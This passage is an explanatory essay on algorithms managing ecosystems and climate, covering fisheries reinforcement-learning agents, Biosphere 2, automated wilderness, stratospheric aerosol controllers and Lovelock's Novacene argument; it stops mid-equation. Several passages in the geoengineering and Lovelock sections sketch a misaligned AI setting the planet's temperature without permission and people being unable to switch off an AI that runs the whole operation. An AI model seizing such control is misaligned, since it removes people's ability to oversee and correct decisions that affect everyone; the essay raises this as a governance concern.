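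Fisheries managers already have simpler rules. A constant-escapement rule lets people catch only the fish above a fixed stock size, such as 50 tonnes, and bans fishing when the stock is below it. A constant-mortality rule lets people catch the same share every year, such as a fifth of the stock after that year's growth. Canada recommends a precautionary rule, which bans fishing when the stock is very low, allows a larger share as it recovers, and then holds the share constant.

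Lapeyrolerie and colleagues first tested an agent on a fishery with one species, for which mathematicians had proved that a constant-escapement rule is best. The agent did not have the growth equation, but its total reward over 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from the best possible. It left slightly more fish in the water than it needed to.

They then gave the agent the real stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell markedly while the fleet reduced its catch only slowly. The agent recommended a lower quota every year and eventually no fishing. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether this would have saved the hake. The result also isn't strong evidence for machine learning, since an ordinary escapement rule would have closed the fishery too.

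*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test, in four simulated fisheries. With a single species, the agent rediscovered constant escapement. With three species, of which people caught only one, all the methods did about equally well. The agent did better than the other methods when people caught two species that were both food for the third. Under the standard rules, which set each catch without regard to the other species, the predator often came close to dying out. The agent cut fishing when the predator became scarce. It still did better when one species' growth rate gradually fell by half, a simple stand-in for climate change.

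In the single-species fishery, though, the agent made the absurd choice to fish heavily when hardly any fish were left. The researchers think this began early in training, when the stock often collapsed and catching the last fish before the run ended brought a higher reward. The agent soon learned to avoid collapses, so it had almost no chance to learn what to do in one. In a real fishery, a bad decision would do the most harm during a collapse. The simulations also assumed that managers could count every fish accurately and that crews would obey every quota.

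In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect counts. They simulated populations of walleye, a popular sport fish, based on about 30 lakes in Alberta. The simulated surveys typically had errors of about 10%, and each year had a 2.5% chance of producing a generation 10 to 30 times the usual size. They compared policies for three separate goals: maximising the total catch, keeping the catch steady, and catching only large trophy fish. The table gives average scores over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years each. Scores are comparable only within a column.

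| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant share each year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned policy, using total weight of fish | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned policy, also using average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, a simple rule with well-chosen settings did as well as the neural networks. Giving the agent the average weight of the fish made the steady-catch policy slightly worse, probably because the agent reacted to survey errors. For trophy fish, the same information raised the score by about 30%. After a huge new generation appeared, the agent held back for about a decade while the fish grew, then caught most of them in a short burst. The tuned rule's low trophy score is partly a fault in the comparison, because catching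 a constant share of the fish is one of the rule's possible settings, and a complete search would have found settings that scored at least 96.

The agent could learn to wait because each 1,000-year run contained about 25 of these huge generations. A real manager would see one about every forty years. Simulation can give an agent experience of rare events, but only if someone has thought to include them and has set their frequency about right.

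More recent work has moved beyond fish. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to hunting as a way to control a fatal deer disease, again in a mathematical model. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) describes an agent that rearranges land uses on a map to increase the estimated value of what nature provides. The agent added 8.50 points of value, less than the 12.95 added by a simple method that always makes the change with the biggest immediate gain. Likely reasons include unfinished training and the agent's incomplete information about which land was protected.

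The Malawi agent's designers also had to decide how much to reward connected habitats and trees along rivers. Different weights produce different maps, and training cannot determine which weights are right.

In another experiment, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues simulated an ecosystem that worsens gradually until it suddenly collapses, and recovers only if conditions improve well past the original tipping point. A manager who only offset each year's damage kept the ecosystem too close to the tipping point, and chance fluctuations eventually caused a collapse in most runs. The agent spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem further from danger, and was ahead of that manager by about the 200th step. In 3 runs out of 100, the ecosystem declined so far that the agent stopped spending to save it.

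That may not have been a mistake, because the researchers had given the ecosystem a value and conservation a cost, and a rescue may not have been worthwhile by those figures. Someone who thought the ecosystem was irreplaceable would have written a different reward. The researchers warn that a badly chosen reward could lead an agent to do damage, and that people may struggle to see why a neural network recommends what it does.

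None of these agents ran a real fishery or landscape. People counted the fish, built the simulations and chose the rewards. To use such a policy on a real lake, they would also have to survey it every year and make sure anglers kept to the limit.

### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

Unlike a simulated lake, which contains only what its programmers put into it, a real ecosystem can contain surprises. In September 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona, for two years. It covered 1.2 hectares and held a small rainforest, a savannah, a desert, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm that grew nearly all the crew's food. Sunlight, electricity and information could come in, but no air was supposed to enter or leave.

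According to a Macmillan textbook, oxygen in the air inside Biosphere 2 fell from 21% to 14%, and the crew grew weak. Each breath then held about as much oxygen as at an altitude of 4,000 metres. In January 1993, sixteen months into the mission, *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message from inside, said, "We don't know where all the oxygen has gone."

The builders had brought in tons of soil to supply carbon for the plants. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process. That alone would have made carbon dioxide rise as quickly as oxygen fell. But Hawkins (2023), who develops a computer simulation of Biosphere 2, points out that oxygen fell much faster than carbon dioxide rose. Some of the carbon dioxide had to be going somewhere else.

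Calcium hydroxide in the walls' bare concrete reacted with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate and water (Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O). This locked the oxygen that the microbes had used in the concrete, where plants couldn't reach it. Researchers later used carbon isotopes, which are atoms of carbon with different masses, to estimate how much carbon dioxide the concrete had absorbed.

The Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014) says the crew lowered the temperature to slow the respiration of the soil, plants and animals. They also ran a machine that removed carbon dioxide from the air, but each molecule it removed contained two oxygen atoms, so it slightly worsened the loss of oxygen.

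In January 1993, Biosphere 2's managers pumped in pure oxygen from outside, and the crew completed their two years. Workers sealed the exposed concrete before a second crew moved in, according to 1440's *Exposed concrete led to oxygen depletion within Biosphere 2*.

An AI manager might have found the cause sooner by comparing the two gases and then testing everything that could absorb carbon dioxide. But an agent trained in a simulation without concrete walls would never have encountered the problem.

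Biosphere 2 makes Earth look more fragile than it is. Carbon passed through its air, plants and soil in about three days, far faster than on Earth, so trouble in one part soon reached the others. Mark Nelson, a member of the first crew, and his co-authors say carbon moves this fast because small closed systems hold so little air, soil and water. Earth has vast reserves of all three, so a manager would have much more time to notice a mistake.

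Biosphere 2 is a better guide to covered settlements and orbital habitats, which might be easier to build than a terraformed Mars. Like Biosphere 2, they would have little air and soil to spare, but help would be much further away. A superintelligence could probably run them better than the eight tired people who farmed Biosphere 2, but it would have to measure and maintain the whole structure as well as the plants.

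### An AI that keeps people out

Biosphere 2 depended on people working inside it. In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), the landscape architect Cantrell, the environmental historian Martin and the ecologist Ellis considered the opposite, a place that a machine would keep wild without anyone working there. They observed that wild places increasingly need intensive human care, and that some projects already use partly automated equipment to sow seeds or remove invasive species. They asked whether a deep-learning system, which uses large neural networks trained on data, could take over all of this care.

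Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020) describes an imaginary system called a "wildness creator" that would constantly look for signs of human influence and remove or block them. It would cancel traffic noise, shut out artificial light, and clear away litter and pollution. It would otherwise leave animals and plants alone. People could still visit, and the place would seem to them to run without human influence.

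That impression would be false, since people would have built the machine and chosen what it removed. This need not matter to the animals, since a bat that hunts better in the dark benefits even if a machine maintains the darkness. But it would matter to people who value wilderness because nobody controls it, since this place would be carefully controlled.

The machine would also struggle to keep out global influences. It could block light from a street lamp at the edge of a reserve, but not a warmer climate. It would have to either let the heat kill the forest or plant trees that can tolerate it. Either way, human changes to the climate would affect the reserve, unless a machine also controlled the temperature of the whole Earth.

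A summary from Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell taught, compares the technology with that of self-driving cars. The comparison helps explain the sensors and software, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing a goal. A passenger tells a car where to go and everyone can agree on whether it has arrived, whereas ecologists don't agree on what a healthy forest should look like or whether it should stay as it is.

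The first published reply, a 2017 letter by Galaz and Mouazen titled *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, argued that people must be able to see how such a system makes its decisions. *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*, a letter from the team that made the original proposal, responded. The demand for transparency is reasonable, because a machine that removed the wrong species could do lasting damage before anyone understood why. It is also hard to reconcile with the original idea, because people who inspect the machine's decisions and overrule those they dislike are managing the reserve again, though less directly.

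Cantrell later questioned the idea of a single best system. Zhang and Cantrell (2023) argue that technology designed only for optimisation and efficiency shuts out other ways of relating to the environment, much as a field with one crop shuts out other plants. They call for a variety of technologies to match the variety of life. Using several systems might also be safer, since a mistake in one would not damage every reserve at once. But if neighbouring reserves had different goals, one machine might protect a deer that the next was set to remove.

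People who manage wilderness today disagree in the same way. In a 2026 exchange, *Response to the letter regarding “Guardians and gardeners”* argues that traditional ideas about leaving wilderness alone may now make it harder to protect. People have suppressed natural fires and warmed the climate, so a forest left alone can lose what made it worth protecting. Others would accept that loss rather than manage a wilderness like a garden. More data could help predict how each policy would affect the trees, but it can't settle which result people ought to prefer.

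Managing an ecosystem also requires deciding which human influences count as damage. The Great Barrier Reef's Indigenous Traditional Owners have cared for the region's land and sea for more than 60,000 years. A machine that treated every human influence as pollution would exclude them as well as traffic noise.

A wildness creator would need no human workers on site, but people would still have to choose its boundaries and tell it what to exclude. The boundaries make it harmless, because people kept out of one valley can live elsewhere. If it managed the whole Earth by the same rule, people would have nowhere to live, even though it was doing what its designers had asked.

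## An algorithm that sets the planet's temperature

Protecting a nature reserve from a warming climate would mean controlling the temperature of the whole Earth. Climate scientists have already written algorithms that do this in simulations through solar geoengineering, which cools a planet by reflecting or blocking some of its sunlight.

The best-known method imitates a large volcanic eruption. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. The gas turned into tiny droplets, called sulphate aerosols, which cooled the ground by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The droplets fell out over the next couple of years. Aircraft could carry the gas up instead, but they would have to keep flying, because the droplets keep falling and the method does not remove any of the carbon dioxide that causes the warming.

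### How the controller works

A feedback controller, such as a household thermostat, measures how far a system is from its target and adjusts an input to close the gap. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, built one for a simulated Earth. Once a year it compares the planet's temperature with the target, then sets how much sulphur dioxide to inject at each of four latitudes (15° and 30° north and south).

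Controlling only the average temperature would not be enough. In earlier simulations that dimmed the Sun or injected aerosols in the tropics, the poles stayed too warm. The north also tended to cool more than the south, which can shift tropical rain. The controller therefore tracks three numbers. Each is an average of surface temperature T over the Earth's area, with a different weight at each latitude ψ:

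- T₀ is the plain average of T.
- T₁ is the average of T × sin ψ, which measures how much warmer the northern half of the planet is than the southern half.
- T₂ is the average of T × ½(3 sin²ψ − 1), which compares the poles with the equator and is negative because the poles are colder.

In the model, the values for 2020 were 288.13, 0.76 and −5.98 kelvin. The algorithm had to keep all three at those values until 2099 in a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. None of the three depends on life, so a machine could use the same rule to keep a lifeless Earth cool.

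The controller starts from a forecast that, without geoengineering, this simulated planet will warm by about 0.0595 °C a year. An even layer of aerosol cools it by about 5.26 °C per unit of optical depth, which measures how much light the layer scatters or absorbs. Offsetting the forecast warming therefore requires increasing the optical depth by 0.0595 ÷ 5.26, or about 0.011, every year.

Forecasts of this kind are never quite right, so the controller adds a correction. For the even layer, the rule is:

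correction = 0.028 × (latest error) + 0.028 × (sum of all errors so far)

The error is the year's average temperature minus the target. The first part of the correction, the proportional term, responds to last year's error. On its own, this term could never quite remove a lasting error, because it would shrink along with the error. The second part, the integral term, keeps growing until the error is gone.

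Suppose the controller is setting the injections for 2030. The forecast calls for an even layer of 0.11. But 2029 was 0.2 °C too warm, and all the errors since 2020, including that one, add up to 0.5 °C. The correction is 0.028 × (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.02, which makes 0.13 in all. If T₁ and T₂ have been exactly on target, the published equations give these amounts of sulphur dioxide, in millions of tonnes:

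| Injection latitude | Forecast alone | With the correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30° south | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 15° south | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 15° north | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 30° north | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the extra gas goes to the south, because an even layer would cool the north more and disturb T₁. The additional 1.1 million tonnes would eventually cool the planet by only about 0.1 °C. Kravitz and colleagues tuned the controller to close gaps over about five years, since the climate responds slowly and a faster correction could overshoot.

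This procedure doesn't require advanced AI, since a person could do each year's calculations on paper. The controller doesn't need data on why the planet is too warm or too cold, so it would inject less after a volcanic eruption just as it would after any other cooling.

### What the controller held steady

In the first 80-year simulation, the average temperature typically stayed within about 0.2 °C of the target. The controller also corrected for a bad forecast. The researchers had based it on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so they overestimated how much gas the south would need. They forecast ever larger injections at 15° south, but the controller used very little there.

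A single simulation can't separate the effects of geoengineering from chance variation in the weather, so Tilmes, Richter and colleagues (2018) ran the controller 20 times from slightly different starting conditions, each time from 2020 to 2099. Their *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project*, better known as GLENS, covered 2,227 simulated years, including the matching runs without geoengineering.

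The average temperature over all 20 runs was 288.24 kelvin, against a target of 288.21. The temperature difference between north and south was slightly too large, because the controller always lagged slightly behind the steadily growing warming. The difference between the equator and the poles drifted further from its target. By the end of the century, it had changed by about 15% of the amount it would have changed without geoengineering.

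Most regions stayed within 1 °C of their starting temperature and all within 2 °C, whereas some warmed by as much as 10 °C without the aerosols. That is a very good result for a rule with three targets. By the end, though, the controller was injecting 52 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about as much as five Pinatubo eruptions. Each 10 million tonnes a year produced roughly 1 °C of cooling. The aerosols also absorbed heat, which warmed the lower tropical stratosphere by about 10 °C and could affect the ozone layer and the winds.

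Aerosols can cool the Arctic only when the Sun is up, while greenhouse gases warm it all year, and most in winter. To get the right annual average, the controller in the 2017 simulation made Arctic summers too cold and left winters too warm. September sea ice, which would otherwise have vanished by about 2050, grew beyond its 2020 extent.

Rain is the more serious problem for people. Carbon dioxide and sunlight affect rainfall differently, so cancelling the warming does not cancel the change in rain. In the 2017 simulation, global rainfall fell below its 2020 level, although it stayed above the level before industrialisation. Later experiments widely reused this controller. Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, reporting that such controllers keep temperatures reasonably stable, even regionally, but not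 rainfall. A farmer who depends on the monsoon could lose a harvest even in a year when the controller hit all three targets.

Adding rainfall to the list of targets can help, but each new target needs another independent way of acting on the climate, such as a different injection season. When Quan and colleagues wrote, no algorithm had controlled more than three climate targets at once. Lee, Chen and colleagues have simulated the first feedback controller for another method, marine cloud brightening, which makes low clouds over the sea more reflective. The controller holds the global average temperature steady by changing the area of cloud it brightens.

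### Machine learning in the control loop

*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposed replacing such simple rules with an agent that learns by trial and error, like the fishing agents described earlier. Quan and colleagues built one, a neural network that uses the patterns of temperature and of rainfall minus evaporation across a simulated planet to set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands each month. Its reward is higher the closer both patterns stay to those of the present day.

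The researchers abruptly doubled carbon dioxide and trained the network repeatedly on the same 30 years. After 34 attempts, its score had risen from −400 to −99, where zero would be perfect. The best constant, uniform layer of aerosol scored −124. When the network had to reverse warming that had already happened, it started with nearly 50% more aerosol than it later needed, to overcome the heat stored in the ocean.

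The climate model was simplified, with a shallow ocean and aerosols that did not drift or clump together. The researchers did not compare the network with the 2017 controller, so nobody yet knows whether the network is better. They estimate that training a network on a state-of-the-art climate model would take about two months on 2,000 processors.

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, instead used a differentiable climate model, which lets software work backwards from a result to find how a small change in each input would have altered it. They warmed the simulated oceans by 4 °C and used an optimiser to choose how much to cool the sea in each of five bands. Because weather is chaotic, the backward calculations get less reliable beyond about two weeks and fail by about four. The optimiser therefore planned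 eight days of cooling at a time, applied the plan, and started again from the resulting weather. Over two years this removed 92% of the warming on land.

The same plan also worked in two models that use machine learning to simulate the atmosphere, though one of them becomes unstable after about a year. When the researchers held the plan fixed at its average instead of constantly changing it, it did just as well, so the benefit in this test came from cooling the right places. The experiment cooled the sea directly, without aerosols or aircraft, and the researchers call it an algorithmic demonstration, not something anyone could deploy.

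AI can also help people see local effects that coarse models miss. *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026) describes using a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to add fine detail to simulated rainfall with and without aerosol injection. That could show a country how a proposed target would affect its rivers, if the model is accurate in a climate unlike any it learned from.

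### Deployment and regulation in 2026

Nobody is controlling Earth's temperature this way, and Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that no large-scale deployment exists. The American start-up Make Sunsets has sent up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits", but by 2025 it had reported releasing about a tenth of a tonne into the stratosphere. The last year of the GLENS simulation needed about 500 million times as much. The US Environmental Protection Agency has been examining whether it could act if the company grew. Another company, Stardust Labs, is developing reflective particles. Some of its staff worked on *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of how candidate minerals react with stratospheric gases.

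Regulation lags behind even this small amount of activity. In September 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change, and that no global framework governs it. The European Union has opened a €35 million tender for research on detecting it, partly because a government or company might start geoengineering without international agreement. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage.

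However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of Earth's temperature. Geoengineering is therefore more likely to come from an agreement between powerful states than from a lone billionaire, though an AI that controlled a large industry would not be a typical rogue actor.

### If the injections stop

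Aerosols offset warming without removing its cause. If injections stopped suddenly, the aerosols would be mostly gone within a couple of years, but the carbon dioxide would remain. The rapid warming that would follow is known as termination shock.

At the end of the century, the aerosols in GLENS were offsetting about 5 °C of warming. If the injections stopped, the oceans would slow the return of that warming. But if half of it came back in the first decade, the planet would warm by 2.5 °C in that time, about four times as fast as in the same high-emission scenario without geoengineering. Forests can't migrate at that speed, and farmers would struggle to adapt. Tilmes and colleagues say that this growing risk is one reason not to treat their simulation as a sensible plan, and that geoengineering could only be responsible alongside deep cuts in emissions.

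The shock would be smaller if the aerosols were offsetting less warming. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, a policy memo, cites UNEP's forecast that warming could peak at 2.2 to 3.6 °C above pre-industrial levels this century. To hold it to 1.5 °C, aerosols would have to offset 0.7 to 2.1 °C, which would take roughly 7 to 21 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at the rate found in GLENS. People could end such a programme safely by reducing the injections over decades while removing carbon dioxide from the air.

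Because of termination shock, the planet could not go long without the supply of sulphur and the aircraft that carry it, but people would not depend on the algorithm in the same way. If the software failed, they could simply repeat last year's injections. Warming would then resume at its ordinary pace of about 0.06 °C a year, and engineers would have plenty of time to write another controller.

Who owns and maintains the aircraft therefore matters a great deal. If human crews fly them, an AI that sets the amounts is easy to replace. If an AI runs the whole operation, including the factories that make spare parts, people will depend on it whether or not it needs them. Those who disagree with its decisions can't safely switch it off until they have their own fleet.

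### Who sets the target

The 2017 controller held the climate of 2020 because its designers chose that target. Kravitz and colleagues describe choosing the most important objectives as a task they are "not qualified to undertake". *Geoengineering as a design problem* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2016) likewise starts with example objectives and then looks for a way to meet them.

Any target temperature helps some people more than others. A low-lying island might want the planet cooler than it was in 2020, while a country that hopes to ship goods through the Arctic might want it warmer. Technical details that look neutral can also favour some people over others. Dubey and colleagues ran their optimiser twice, once to restore the average land temperature and once to restore its pattern from place to place. Both removed a similar share of the average warming, but the first run concentrated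 the cooling on the equator, which dried out the tropical rain belt. The error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller in the second run, which took about 10% more effort. An official who saw only the average temperature would have had no reason to prefer the second.

Quan and colleagues used a reward that weights all areas equally by size, so a square kilometre of empty ocean counts as much as one in Bangladesh. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm but would be a strange way to govern. Weighting by population would favour crowded countries, and weighting by economic output would favour rich ones.

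Benjamin Bratton, in *Planetary Sapience*, makes an ambitious case for managing the planet with the help of machines. He directs a research programme at the Berggruen Institute and teaches at the University of California, San Diego. He uses "planetary-scale computation" to mean the satellites, cables, sensors and data centres that now surround the Earth. He first argues that we know about climate change only because of this equipment, since calculating a global average temperature requires measurements from everywhere and computers to combine them.

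Second, he argues that people have already transformed the planet, chaotically and often by accident, so leaving it alone is no longer an option. He concludes that the response to man-made climate change must be "equally anthropogenic". He calls this response terraforming, though he means on Earth, and includes geoengineering and automation in it. He wants less computing power used to predict what individual customers will do next and more used to keep ecosystems viable. Human and machine intelligence would work together. His example is AlphaGo, a Go program that in 2016 played a move experts said no human would have imagined.

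Bratton is right about measurement. GLENS could not work without it, and neither could any treaty that relied on detecting secret injections. His second point is weaker than it looks. Having damaged the climate by accident gives people a reason to act deliberately, but they could do that by cutting emissions. The Go example leaves out the main difficulty, which is that no rule settles which temperature is best, whereas players can judge a surprising move in Go by whether it helps win the game. Bratton says the vision must come from the purposes we use computers for, not from the computers, but he offers no procedure for choosing between purposes when people disagree.

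Many people would answer that the choice must therefore stay with humans. This could be a claim about ability, that people would choose better than a machine, or about legitimacy, that they have a right to choose. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a machine that predicts the effects of every target perfectly and knows what each person on Earth wants. An objection about ability alone should then disappear.

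Today people know things that no climate model contains, such as which well runs dry first or what a glacier means to a village. But a machine could ask them, and it might consult more people than any summit does. Humans don't have a great record at this task either. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London in which scientists, soldiers and former officials played governments and other groups. They never reached an agreement, and some delegations left convinced that rivals had secret programmes, though some of that suspicion had no basis in the scenario. A machine that the delegations trusted to verify the facts might have helped.

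Even a machine that knew exactly what each temperature target would cost every country would still need a rule for choosing between targets. Suppose one target would cost three equally populous countries $0, $1 billion and $8 billion, and another would cost each of them $4 billion. The first costs less in total and would win a vote by two to one, but the second is much better for the country that would lose most. Knowing these costs doesn't settle whether to minimize the total, follow the vote or protect the worst-off. The machine could point out that under the first target the two luckier countries could compensate the third and leave all three better off than under the second, but someone would still need the authority to make them pay.

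So the stronger claim is about legitimacy. People who must live under a decision have a reason to want a say in it, even if someone else would decide better, just as most adults would object to a stranger who took over their savings and invested them well. The same argument counts against one government or company setting the temperature for everybody, but it does not show that an AI would need humans. A misaligned AI could choose its own target temperature and hold the planet there without anyone's permission for as long as its aircraft flew.

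Legitimacy also doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. In Britain, for example, the elected government sets an inflation target and the central bank adjusts interest rates to meet it. People could choose a temperature in the same way, leave the yearly injections to an algorithm, and perhaps ask an AI to propose the target. They would need to be able to change their minds later. If the injections were masking several degrees of warming, that would mean keeping enough aircraft, sulphur and trained crews to take over from the algorithm.

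## Lovelock's argument that machines would need the living Earth

The algorithm in those simulations cools the planet because people gave it a target. In *Novacene*, published in July 2019, the British scientist James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines would want a cool Earth for their own sake, and that this would protect us. He calls the machines cyborgs, although they are made entirely of engineered materials, and they descend from AI systems that learned to design and build themselves.

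The argument has four steps, most of which appear in an extract from the book reprinted by Fisk (2019), in *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene*:

1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually overheat Earth.
2. Living things have kept Earth cool so far, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. Electronic beings also need a cool planet. Lovelock puts the upper limit for both kinds of life at close to 50 °C.
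4. The machines will realise that organic life is the available cooling system, so they will preserve it, humans included. They may add geoengineering of their own.

He therefore expected no war between people and machines. Lovelock (2020) writes in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, another extract, that "Gaia will keep the peace." But he says only that the machines will need us and other organic life "initially at least". He thought the machines would see us roughly as we see plants, as extremely slow creatures, and might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

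### The Gaia hypothesis and Daisyworld

The second step comes from the Gaia hypothesis, the claim by Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis that life helps keep Earth's surface fit for life. Lovelock began to form the idea while helping NASA look for life on Mars. Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who helped him write *Novacene*, says in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock noticed the Martian atmosphere is chemically stable while Earth's is not. Lovelock concluded that life causes the instability on Earth and that Mars is dead.

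Biologists objected that daffodils and bacteria can't plan for the good of a planet. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, to show that they don't need to (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008, *Daisyworld*). Watson and Lovelock (1983) present the full model in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect. It grows only black daisies, which reflect 25% of the sunlight that hits them, and white ones, which reflect 75%. Bare ground reflects 50%. Both kinds of daisy grow at a rate that depends on their own temperature T:

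growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

The daisies grow fastest at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. They die at a constant rate of 0.3 and can spread only onto bare ground. The population is therefore steady when the growth rate times the fraction of the planet that is bare equals 0.3.

Black daisies absorb more light and are always 10 °C warmer than white ones. For both to survive, they must grow equally fast, so their temperatures must be equally far from the ideal. The black ones settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. Both then grow at a rate of about 0.92, which leaves 33% of the planet bare. The daisies always share the other 67%, and only the mix of colours changes.

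The planet's temperature depends on how much sunlight it absorbs, and so on that mix. Solving the published equations for three strengths of sunlight gives:

| Sunlight | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 100% | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 120% | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

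When the sun brightens, black daisies get too hot and grow more slowly, while white ones get closer to their ideal temperature and spread. The whiter planet reflects more light, which more than offsets the stronger sun. The daisies therefore cool the planet slightly without aiming to.

The daisies' regulation reaches its limit at about 1.56 times normal sunlight, when white daisies cover most of the planet and can cool it no further. A little extra heat then kills them, the ground darkens, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C. Lovelock feared something similar on Earth. In *Gaia's Fever*, he compares the planet to himself at 99, still working but much less able to survive an accident.

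Watson and Lovelock also tried to make the model fail by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that both colours cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady. The model works because daisies grow best at a particular temperature. If they warm or cool the planet too far from that temperature, they grow more slowly, which limits further change.

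That shows self-regulation is possible without foresight, but not that Earth works this way. Watson and Lovelock themselves called extrapolation to Earth "rather tenuous". In the abstract of a critique, the geoscientist James Kirchner accepts that organisms greatly affect their environment but denies that the effects naturally stabilise it. Many of these effects make the climate less stable. For example, soil microbes give off more carbon dioxide as they warm, which causes more warming.

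Other critics were blunter. Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism", and John Maynard Smith called it "an evil religion". According to *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that life may sometimes help to keep the planet habitable, but as a lucky by-product of evolution. Even Andrew Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, later suggested that complex life could never have arisen on a planet without a stable climate, so any observers will necessarily find that their planet's climate has been stable.

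If Watson is right, Earth's four billion years of good luck may not continue, so a machine that needed a cool planet would have less reason to rely on Gaia to keep it cool.

Gaia also has defenders, including the French thinker Bruno Latour, who called it the greatest discovery of its time. According to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon says it has become quite important to our understanding of life in the universe. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) added mutation to Daisyworld and found that natural selection could widen the range over which the daisies regulate temperature. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) offers a response to the objection that planets don't reproduce. Conditions that last longer accumulate, so a planet can end up in a stable state without competing against other planets.

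Lovelock's argument about machines would hold without the strong version of Gaia, though, if life cools Earth a lot, whether or not it regulates anything, and machines couldn't easily replace that cooling.

### How quickly life cools the planet

Life's main long-term cooling effect comes from the weathering of silicate rock. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide, becomes slightly acidic and dissolves the rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. The concrete in Biosphere 2 trapped carbon in much the same way.

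Dissolving rock removes carbon dioxide from the air even without life. Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981), in *A negative feedback mechanism for the long-term stabilization of Earth's surface temperature*, proposed that this process works as a thermostat. When the planet warms, rock dissolves faster and removes more carbon dioxide, which cools the planet again. A dead Earth would still have this thermostat but would settle at a higher temperature, because living things make the rock dissolve faster.

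*The Geobiology of Weathering* (Schwartzman, 2015) lists several ways that living things speed up the weathering of rock. The most important is probably that plants and microbes hold soil in place, which keeps a huge surface area of small grains in contact with water. Roots and microbes also fill the soil with carbon dioxide, fungi release acids, and ants and worms turn the soil over. In one field study in New Hampshire, rock under lichen lost magnesium 16 times as fast as bare rock. In another, in Iceland, plants sped up the loss of several elements by factors of two to five.

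David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk argued in 1989 that Earth would probably be intolerably hot without this effect, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How Organic Life Makes Earth Livable* reported at the time. Schwartzman now estimates that life as a whole makes weathering 10 to 100 times faster, with plants responsible for a factor of about ten. Others think plants do less, and *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) gives a range of 2 to 10.

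A rough calculation turns these factors into temperatures. Suppose life makes weathering B times faster. If it vanished, the planet would warm until the heat and extra carbon dioxide had made up the difference:

e^(ΔT/13.7) × r^0.25 = B

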